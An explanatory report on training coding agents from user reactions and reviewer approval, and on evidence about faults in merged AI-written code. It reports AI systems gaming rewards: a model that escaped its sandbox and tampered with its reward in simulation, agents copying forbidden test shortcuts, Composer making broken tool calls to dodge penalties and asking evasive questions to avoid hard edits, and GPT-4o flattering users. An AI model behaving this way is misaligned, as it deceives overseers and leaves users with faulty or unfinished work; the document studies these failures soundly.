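Anthropic then tested how far such habits might spread by deliberately training a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of awarding rewards. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during a real training run or a quality check had found that cheating was possible. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm to get them. In simulations, it escaped its sandbox and attacked other computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons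 to satisfy a grader.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the training caused the misbehaviour. However, another language model simulated the results of every command, so no real system was at risk. The training also concentrated on flawed environments, which are far less common in an ordinary training run. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026 to check them, it flagged over 10% for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed its automated warnings, and flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

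Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's systems and found some of it. None of these studies tested the effect of rewarding a model for code that an honest reviewer mistakenly approves. Cheating an automated grader is an obvious violation, often of explicit instructions, so it may teach a model a lesson about breaking rules that writing such code does not.

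Approval can also spread cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden shortcut could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read a record of each other's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing another agent's shortcut marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so the effect came entirely from the text the agents had read.

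The copying came partly from the approval and partly from the example. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted shortcut and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

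The habit mostly did not carry over to a fresh agent. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure dropped to 39%. In a repository, though, a merged shortcut stays where later agents can read it. If a company also trained its next agent on the merged code, that agent could learn the shortcut without seeing it in the repository.

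## What happened when products were trained on their users' reactions?

Cursor has published the fullest accounts of training coding models on live users' reactions. It used the method first on Tab, the model that suggests a developer's next edit, and later on Composer, its coding agent. Both models improved on the measures Cursor reported. Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties for bad work, and Cursor had to change the training to stop both.

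### Teaching Tab when to show nothing

A model that offers a suggestion at every pause will often be wrong, and each wrong suggestion interrupts the developer. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't guess what the developer is about to type, and in those cases it's best to show nothing.

One solution is to put a separate filter in front of the model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a filter that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It combined 11 pieces of information, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score. Copilot made no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

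Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to hold back. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only when p is above 25%. The average is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%. A company could set any other threshold t by rewarding an acceptance with 1 − t and a rejection with −t. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

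Tab learns from the rewards when a suggestion is worth showing, without being given the value of p. The method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. But a model can raise its accept rate without writing better code. Suppose half of its suggestions have a 50% chance of acceptance and the other half have a 10% chance, for an overall rate of 30%. If the model stops showing the weaker half, the rate rises to 50%, even though the remaining suggestions are unchanged.

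Multiplying the two changes gives a rough idea of how many suggestions users accepted in total. For Tab, 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, so users accepted almost the same number as before. GitHub has published similar figures for three releases of its own next-edit model in a single year:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
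| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column assumes that the changes are relative to the previous model and that the accept rate counts only suggestions users saw. If so, only GitHub's April release clearly increased the number of suggestions people accepted. The other three mainly reduced the number of unwanted suggestions developers saw. That is a benefit, and developers had complained to GitHub about seeing too many, but the figures don't measure the quality of the accepted code.

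GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to its post *The road to better completions*. It now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

An early version of the newer model had the opposite problem. During reinforcement learning, it began to write longer completions padded with comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

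### A new version of Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on live sessions removes the need to guess how users would react.

Each round of live training starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The process takes about five hours, so most of the data comes from the version being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that using older data would make over-optimisation more likely. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and the model needs large batches to make progress.

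One of the tests is CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. In the version Cursor used to evaluate Composer 2, the median task required changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public versions of SWE-bench. Cursor also scores code quality, so CursorBench is a better check on a live agent than a public benchmark that only runs tests.

A gradual decline could still go unnoticed. If Cursor compares each version only with the one before it, a loss of 0.1 percentage points would look like noise. At one release every five hours, such losses would add up to more than three points in a week. Cursor could detect the decline by also comparing each new version with a much older one.

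To measure the effect on users, Cursor ran A/B tests, in which some users get the old model and others get the new one over the same period. It reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two measures are small. Cursor gives no starting values or margins of error, but if 80% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, about 82% would persist afterwards. The shorter wait could also have caused some of the drop in complaints.

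The persistence figure is a form of code survival, but Cursor doesn't say how long an edit has to remain in the codebase to count. The length of time matters because the invoice patch with the wrong time zone would persist until the customer in Auckland complained. Most sessions are short enough that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the rewards probably depend mostly on what users notice in that hour.

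### How Composer avoided penalties

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. A call that doesn't follow the format fails. Cursor originally discarded training examples with these invalid calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one on a task it was likely to fail.

The model may have learned to make broken calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Suppose that on some kind of hard task, the model makes an ordinary attempt 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time. The ordinary attempts keep failing, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the broken call becomes more likely, even though it never earns a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

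The other failure was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky.

Under the rewards in the Tab example, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance loses 0.15 on average, while asking a question instead would earn 0. Tab was meant to hold back in such cases, since the developer hadn't asked for a suggestion. But Composer's users had asked for a change, and an agent that avoids difficult changes leaves the hardest work to them.

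Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and not rush into editing, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. The reward should favour asking in some cases and editing in others. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed, so the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't say how.

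Some of Cursor's measures might have improved meanwhile. If the company calculates persistence as a share of the edits made, an agent that avoids risky edits will score higher. Cursor's tests for Composer 2 include one for over-eager editing, which an agent that asked too many questions would probably pass easily. Its test on ambiguous requests might have caught the problem. A company that measures how much of an agent's work users keep should therefore also measure how much of the requested work the agent does.

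### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects the data, interprets it or calculates the reward. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report about the training system.

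This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice. A developer who asks for a fix and gets needless questions will probably complain or choose another model. Live training also lets Cursor correct a faulty reward quickly, whereas a fault in a simulated environment may go unnoticed until after release.

But users' annoyance helps only if the reward reflects it. Composer asked real users its evasive questions, and the reward continued to reinforce this behavior. Cursor credits monitoring with the discovery, so engineers seem to have found the problem by watching the edit rate, not from the user reactions that the training system recorded.

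Both failures were also easy to measure, because software can detect invalid tool calls and calculate the share of responses that contain edits. Hidden defects are much harder to count. If Composer stopped the invoice program from crashing by printing the wrong date, the user would probably keep the edit and not complain, so the patch would count as a success on both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction.

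Jackson and colleagues also argue, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But users can only react to whether the code seems to work. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward based on simple checks led people to accept more wrong programs. Cursor's posts don't report how often users kept wrong code, so we can't tell from them whether anything similar happened with Composer.

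Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would be less frequent, but Jackson and colleagues think it would be clearer, because the user would be judging a complete result. A complete result may be easier to try out than a single edit, but it contains more code to check, and the user will have watched less of it being written.

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that real users can be quite forgiving of a fault. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal,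 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users in A/B tests seemed to like the model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The company said in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

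The update didn't involve code, and it combined several changes, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. But it shows that a model can do well in an A/B test based on users' reactions and still be one the company soon regrets releasing. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days, but a security flaw in code that users had accepted might take longer to notice.

### What other companies disclose

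Other companies say less about how they use reactions to code. Their terms state what data they may train on, but usually not whether they use an accepted edit as an example for the model to imitate, as a reward, or only as a statistic.

GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees before it extended the practice to individual Copilot users in April 2026. It reported "meaningful improvements" from the employees' data, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and planned to add data from its own employees. The terms for individual users allow training on code snippets from a Copilot session in a private repository, but GitHub says it doesn't train on the code stored there.

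GitHub's next-edit model shows how indirect the link between users' reactions and training can be. GitHub first trained it on internal pull requests, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests show the finished change but not the order of the edits or abandoned attempts, and they contain few examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub got better results by recording volunteers as they edited code.

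For reinforcement learning, GitHub then used a large reasoning model to grade edits on whether they are correct and easy to read on screen. Users' reactions matter later, when GitHub tries promising models on a small share of live requests and compares how often people accept or hide each model's suggestions. Choosing models this way also optimises for approval, but much more weakly than turning every reaction into a reward. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer and found none good enough to replace the existing model.

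Anthropic's *Data usage* states that the company will train new models on sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user's model-improvement setting is on. The company doesn't train generative models on business customers' code or prompts unless they have chosen to provide them for training.

When someone on a consumer plan clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains. Business customers who send a rating or bug report also give permission for training, according to the page of the same name for commercial products. But Anthropic cannot use answers to the "How is Claude doing this session?" survey in Claude Code for training.

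These terms can change. In an earlier version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised not to train generative models on feedback about Claude Code and to keep feedback transcripts for only 30 days. The company now keeps transcripts sent with the `/feedback` command for five years and says it may use the feedback to improve its products and services.

Among smaller companies, Augment Code claims most directly to have trained on developers' behaviour. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes training the company's code-completion model on how developers interact with their editor. Dong says this improved the model as much as doubling its size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data. The data came from Augment's own developers and from users who had opted in. As with Cursor's results, this is the company's own account of its product.

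Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a model outside the Composer line, trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. A model can learn from such interactions without being rewarded for approval, for example by predicting what happens next in a session.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, may train models on the edit histories, prompts and AI responses of users who share detailed data. If a user stops sharing, JetBrains may keep training for up to a year on the data it already holds, and it may keep using the resulting models after it deletes the data. Zed, which makes another code editor, trains on customers' data only if they explicitly opt in.

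The exclusions affect whose approval the models learn from. By default, neither GitHub nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on data from anyone who has turned on Privacy Mode, which a company with confidential code has good reason to do. Individual users are therefore probably overrepresented in the data, and many of them may accept an agent's work without a second reviewer.

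## Is approved agent code wrong, insecure or hard to maintain in practice?

Cursor and GitHub measure whether users keep an agent's code, but a user can keep a faulty patch for months without noticing the fault. Other researchers have looked for faults in code that developers had accepted. In open-source projects, agents' merged changes seem to need fixing more often than people's, and projects that adopt an AI coding tool end up with more complex code. The evidence on security is mixed, and people often merge agents' code without reading it. None of these studies can show whether training for approval caused the faults.

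### Reverts and bug fixes after the merge

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

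Meanwhile, people reviewed less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests still got a human approval without a comment.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If the new code had been much worse, that share should have risen. It also didn't rise when individual developers started using AI, compared with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

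This is the best evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures are coarse. The study counted reverts without tracing which change each one undid, so it can't compare the revert rates of AI-written and other code. Revert counts also miss faults that nobody has noticed, and a developer with a fast agent may prefer to repair a bad change with another pull request instead of reverting it.

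The growth in bug fixes fits that last possibility. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, but bug fixes had grown 2.6 times. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. They also say their measures don't cover defects nobody acted on, incidents such as outages, or maintainability.

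The evidence from open-source projects is less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests had a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's. The human rate was therefore about 2.8%, a difference of less than two percentage points. The company study could easily have missed a difference that small, because the p-values for its bug-fix comparison imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way.

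In the same paper, the information available at the time of the merge barely differed between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't, so a company training on merges couldn't easily use it to filter out faulty patches. The changed code itself was more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a model that used the code to predict later modifications moderately better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.671.

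### Vulnerabilities, and whether anyone looked for them

*Not All Agents Are Equal* compared agents' and people's pull requests using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. No type of weakness was clearly more common in the agents' code. Weak encryption and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, appeared somewhat more often in the agents' code, but the counts were small and the differences were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many weaknesses at once.

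Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to show signs of a password or access key written directly into the code (0.9% versus 2.2%). The rate for agents varied widely by product, from 0.5% for Codex and Cursor to 3.3% for Claude Code. These differences might come from the models, the projects that use each product, or the tasks people give it.

These results are mildly encouraging about the kinds of fault the analysis can recognise. They are weaker evidence about faults such as the missing check in the holiday-system experiment. An agent that had learned to avoid recognisable faults but leave hidden ones in its code would also do well on this comparison.

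*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) looked for problems that remained in agents' bug fixes after they were merged. It used SonarQube, which checks code against fixed rules and flags "security hotspots", places where a person should check for a risk. Faster merges and higher acceptance rates did not consistently go with better code. Agents that contributed more pull requests introduced more problems, mostly because they changed more code. The analysis compares agents only with one another, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer problems.

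None of this work measures how many vulnerabilities reviewers caught in agents' pull requests before merging. The evidence on whether anyone inspected the code is better. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied pull requests that change both a program and the system that deploys it, where a mistake can expose everything the program runs on. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' pull requests of this kind were merged without human inspection.

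Even among outside contributors with no special privileges, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests than for people's, so project owners merging their own work doesn't fully explain the gap. If people's pull requests had an 80% chance of review (odds of 4 to 1), agents' would have about a 59% chance (1.45 to 1). The paper also warns about agents' changes to a project's automated checks. If nobody reviews such a change, a passing result may no longer mean that the code works, and a training pipeline that relies on tests and merges would count the patch as a success both for passing and for being merged.

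Other data suggest that the shortage of review depends heavily on who uses the agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

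In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Projects also approved AI-assisted work faster, and with less scrutiny, when it came from developers with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Newcomers might need more checking when an AI has written part of their code, since they're less likely to know what it could break.

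Even a careful reading might not have been enough. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) presents a set of real code changes that introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. To spot the flaw in one of them, a reviewer has to connect code that passes messages between processes with the way Windows manages access to resources, and know which process should trust which. The paper also cites evidence that vulnerabilities missed at review can persist for years. A study that follows merged code for 30 days will miss most such faults, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

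### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

The strongest evidence of lasting harm is about maintainability. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects containing a Cursor configuration file and used the file's first appearance as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had similar histories but never adopted it.

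The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that here uses projects that haven't adopted Cursor to estimate how the adopters would have changed without it. For example, if a project's complexity score would have risen from 100 to 110 without Cursor but actually rose to 156, the estimated effect is 156 ÷ 110, an increase of about 42%. The estimate is sound only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends before adoption were similar enough to pass the study's test, but that can't prove they would have stayed similar.

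The researchers took their quality measures from SonarQube. Its complexity score is meant to capture how hard code is to understand, and they used the total for the whole project. They used a second model to check how much of each increase remained after allowing for project size.

| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | Effect of Cursor after allowing for project size |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | Not applicable |
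| Warnings from SonarQube | +30% | None detected |
| Code complexity | +42% | +9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, could be chance | Not tested |

The headline increases therefore mostly reflect the larger amount of code. A bigger project has more places for warnings to appear, and projects growing at the same speed without Cursor might have accumulated just as many. The 9% increase in complexity is the better evidence that the code itself was harder to understand. (The paper's discussion section gives the overall increase in complexity as 25%, which doesn't match the 42% in its results.)

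The added complexity seems to have slowed later development. In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. Across all the projects, those that became more complex later added code more slowly, which is a more direct sign that code is hard to maintain than a complexity score is. But the slowdown was too large for complexity alone to explain, and the researchers suspect that some developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it.

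But a controlled experiment, cited by He and colleagues in their later study of the company, found no maintainability penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI assistance. A controlled experiment is better at isolating the effect of the code itself, but it can't show what happens as many changes accumulate over a year.

Much of the code in the Cursor study was probably never reviewed by a second person, since the median project had three contributors and had received 18 pull requests in its history. The study therefore comes closer to measuring code that developers accepted in their editors than code that reviewers approved. It also doesn't test Cursor's training on user reactions, because it followed projects only until August 2025 and their developers could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

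### Duplicated functions and friendly reviewers

Suppose an agent fixes the invoice program by writing a new function that formats dates, although the project already has one. The patch works, but a developer who later corrects the original function may not know that the copy needs the same correction.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. They converted each function into a list of numbers intended to represent what it does, so that functions doing the same job get similar lists even if their wording differs. They compared every new function with the project's existing functions and scored the pull request by its closest match. They excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

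This doesn't contradict the Cursor study, which found no clear increase in duplicated lines. SonarQube looks for long stretches of nearly identical text, so it may miss the duplication when a language model rewrites an existing function from scratch.

The score has a weakness, because a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match. If each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request that adds five has a 41% chance of containing at least one near-duplicate. Agents could therefore score higher just by adding more functions per pull request. The result also comes from a single project, and the paper doesn't say that it counted only merged pull requests.

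Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotions in human review comments from 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's work more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that reviewers don't punish agents for redundant code because the code looks plausible.

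That conclusion goes further than the data, because the study never compared how reviewers reacted to redundant and non-redundant pull requests. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry at a machine. A polite comment can also come with a rejection, and a company training on merges would record only the rejection. The study gives some reason to think that agents duplicate existing functions more than people do, at least in one project, but it doesn't show that reviewers fail to notice the duplication.

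### Why reviewers began asking for more changes

Reviewers at many companies have become more demanding since coding agents arrived. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted coding agents at different times. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes rose by 12 percentage points after adoption, from a baseline of 13%. That article is AI-generated, but Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) also reports that the share almost doubled.

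Firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed tasks didn't clearly increase. Comments per pull request rose 35%, and the average time in review rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

Weaker drafts are one obvious explanation for why reviewers found more problems. Pull requests didn't get noticeably bigger, so the increase wasn't simply due to more code in each one. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair, but acknowledges that the study reports averages for whole firms and didn't measure draft quality directly.

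Stricter review could also explain why a larger share of pull requests was sent back, even if the code was no worse. A junior engineer interviewed for the study said that after AI-generated commits caused outages, new rules required senior approval for AI-generated code. A senior engineer might well request changes to code that a colleague would have approved.

By a rough calculation, the additional pull requests probably can't account for the whole increase. If a firm used to produce 100 pull requests and now produces 123, the extra 23 make up about 19% of the total. If reviewers still sent back 13% of the original 100, they would have to send back about 77% of the extra ones for the overall share to reach 25%, which seems too high. It's more likely that agents also wrote many of the pull requests people used to write, or that reviewers became stricter with everyone.

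The engineer's account suggests that both things happened, with bad code from agents leading to stricter rules. To separate them, the researchers would need to look at pull requests written by people in the same firms. If reviewers had become stricter in general, they would send more of those back too. If they had become stricter only with AI-generated code, this comparison would not separate the two explanations, and the firms would need a labelling experiment like the one at Microsoft.

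By contrast, at the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments, which are weak evidence about the code.

More requested changes do not mean that worse code was merged, because each request concerns a draft and the author may have fixed the problem before the merge. The approved code could even have improved if reviewers became stricter. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, said of an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. However, that version covered only 500 companies, and Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering work.

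### Could training explain the faults?

Two of the studies suggest that different kinds of training may be partly to blame. Huang and colleagues point to training on human preferences, which could favour code that looks helpful. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* suggests that training may prioritise passing tests over readability. Neither study tested its explanation. Finding a duplicated function in merged code doesn't support one explanation over the other, because the function can pass every test and also satisfy a reviewer who doesn't know about the original.

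Limited ability could produce the same fault, since an agent can't reuse a function it hasn't found. Farrag reasoned that if this were the problem, reviewers would point agents to code outside the change more often as repositories got larger, and the increase would be steeper than for people. The data supported this only weakly, and the result depended on how the analysis was done. However, more than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened from a personal account. Those developers may already have told the agent about code it would otherwise have missed.

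Hurried review could also explain many of the faults. An agent never trained on approval would still make mistakes, and more of them would be merged if nobody read the code. Task choice could push the results in either direction. People may give agents safer work, as He and colleagues suspect happened at the company they studied, or use them for quick experiments in projects where quality matters less.

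The way a team uses its agent may also affect code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) re-examined a sample of open-source projects that had adopted AI coding tools, first assembled for *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). Of the 509 projects it could trace, 273 had saved configuration for their AI tools in the repository. The paper found a smaller decline in code quality after adoption among the projects with configuration. These projects were also more popular and more active, so their general engineering habits might explain the difference. Either way, projects using an identically trained model could end up with code of different quality.

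Comparing commercial agents wouldn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval in training. Codex, Copilot and Claude Code differ in their models, instructions, users and typical tasks, and their makers don't disclose how much of the training rewarded approval. Comparing two versions of one product is little better, because a new version usually changes several things at once.

A convincing comparison would use three copies of one model, with one left unchanged, one trained with rewards from tests, and one trained with rewards from reviewers' verdicts. The two trained copies would get the same tasks and the same amount of training. All three would then attempt every request from a group of real projects, and a reviewer would see one of the three patches, chosen at random, without knowing which copy wrote it. The random choice would keep differences in tasks from biasing the results, and hiding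 the author would keep reviewers from holding the copies to different standards.

Other experts would then audit every patch the reviewers had seen, or a random sample of both approved and rejected ones. They could run more thorough tests, attack the code, and ask another developer to build a new feature on top of it. Without the rejected patches, they couldn't tell whether a copy had become better at writing code or only better at getting it approved. To measure the false approval rate, they would follow Wen and colleagues and use only requests for which every copy had written a faulty patch. Otherwise, a more capable copy might seem more misleading just because its few remaining mistakes were on harder tasks.

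| Result of the audit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more faulty patches from the copy trained on verdicts than from either of the others | Training for approval made faults harder to notice |
| Reviewers approve more faulty patches from both trained copies than from the original | Training of either kind removed the obvious faults and left the subtle ones |
| Reviewers approve faulty patches from all three copies equally often | The faults that get through come from the model's limits or from weak review, not from this training |

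The experiment would be expensive but feasible. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 4.5% of one group's merges needed a fix, compared with 2.8% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 1,900 merged pull requests from each copy, and more if many came from the same projects. Counting fixes would still miss faults that nobody had noticed, so the audit would have to supply the main result.

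## Can an AI reviewer supply the signal instead?

Auditing thousands of patches would take a lot of expert time, and people already struggle to keep up with ordinary reviews. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by ArmorCode, which sells security software, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge (Help Net Security, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026). Anthropic gave a similar reason for launching an AI reviewer, saying customers had told it that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads" (The Hans India, *Anthropic Introduces AI-Powered Code Review to Ease Developer Workloads*).

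A company could instead use a language model to review every patch. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 training tasks. One person would need more than 40 years to review all 160,000 patches at half an hour each. The cheapest tier of GitHub's AI reviewer had a median cost of $0.19 per review in GitHub's tests, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). At that rate, reviewing all the patches would cost about $30,000. Anthropic's reviewer typically costs $15 to $25 per pull request, which would bring the total to around $3 million.

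Checking a change can also take much less computation than writing it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's account of its own reviewer. To write the invoice patch, an agent has to find the date function, work out where the program stores time zones and choose between several possible fixes. A reviewer can reject the patch with one example of a wrong date, but approving it is harder because the reviewer has to rule out every fault that matters. The saving in computation therefore applies mainly to finding faults, and a reviewer that finds none may have stopped looking too soon.

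### Which comments are worth posting?

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that pointed out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It suited simpler tasks and wasn't practical to deploy, but Trębacz and colleagues drew on that research for a newer reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This reviewer can open any file in the repository and run the code. When GPT-5 saw only the edited lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further.

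Even a good reviewer can make too many comments. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want it to post comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that the comment is right or wrong. C_saved is what the developer saves if the comment is right, C_verification is the effort of checking it, and C_false alarm is the extra damage if it is wrong.

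Suppose a bug would take the developer 60 minutes to deal with later, checking the comment takes 5, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 10 minutes because she trusts the reviewer less afterwards. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. With a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 5 − 8 = −1, so the reviewer should leave it out. It should also leave out a correct remark about a typo that would save her only 3 minutes. But if a leaked password would take the company 100 hours to deal with, a warning is worth posting even with a 1% chance of being right.

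C_saved is hard to estimate. A developer who doesn't understand an attack may see no value in a warning about it, so a reviewer trained on her reactions would learn that such warnings are worth little. Human approval is a poor signal about security for the same reason.

The formula also means that a review without comments shows only that the reviewer found nothing worth interrupting somebody for, not that it approved the patch. If a company rewarded its agent for every patch that drew no comments, the agent would earn full reward for patches with faults that the reviewer noticed but wasn't confident enough to mention.

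### Training needs a stricter reviewer

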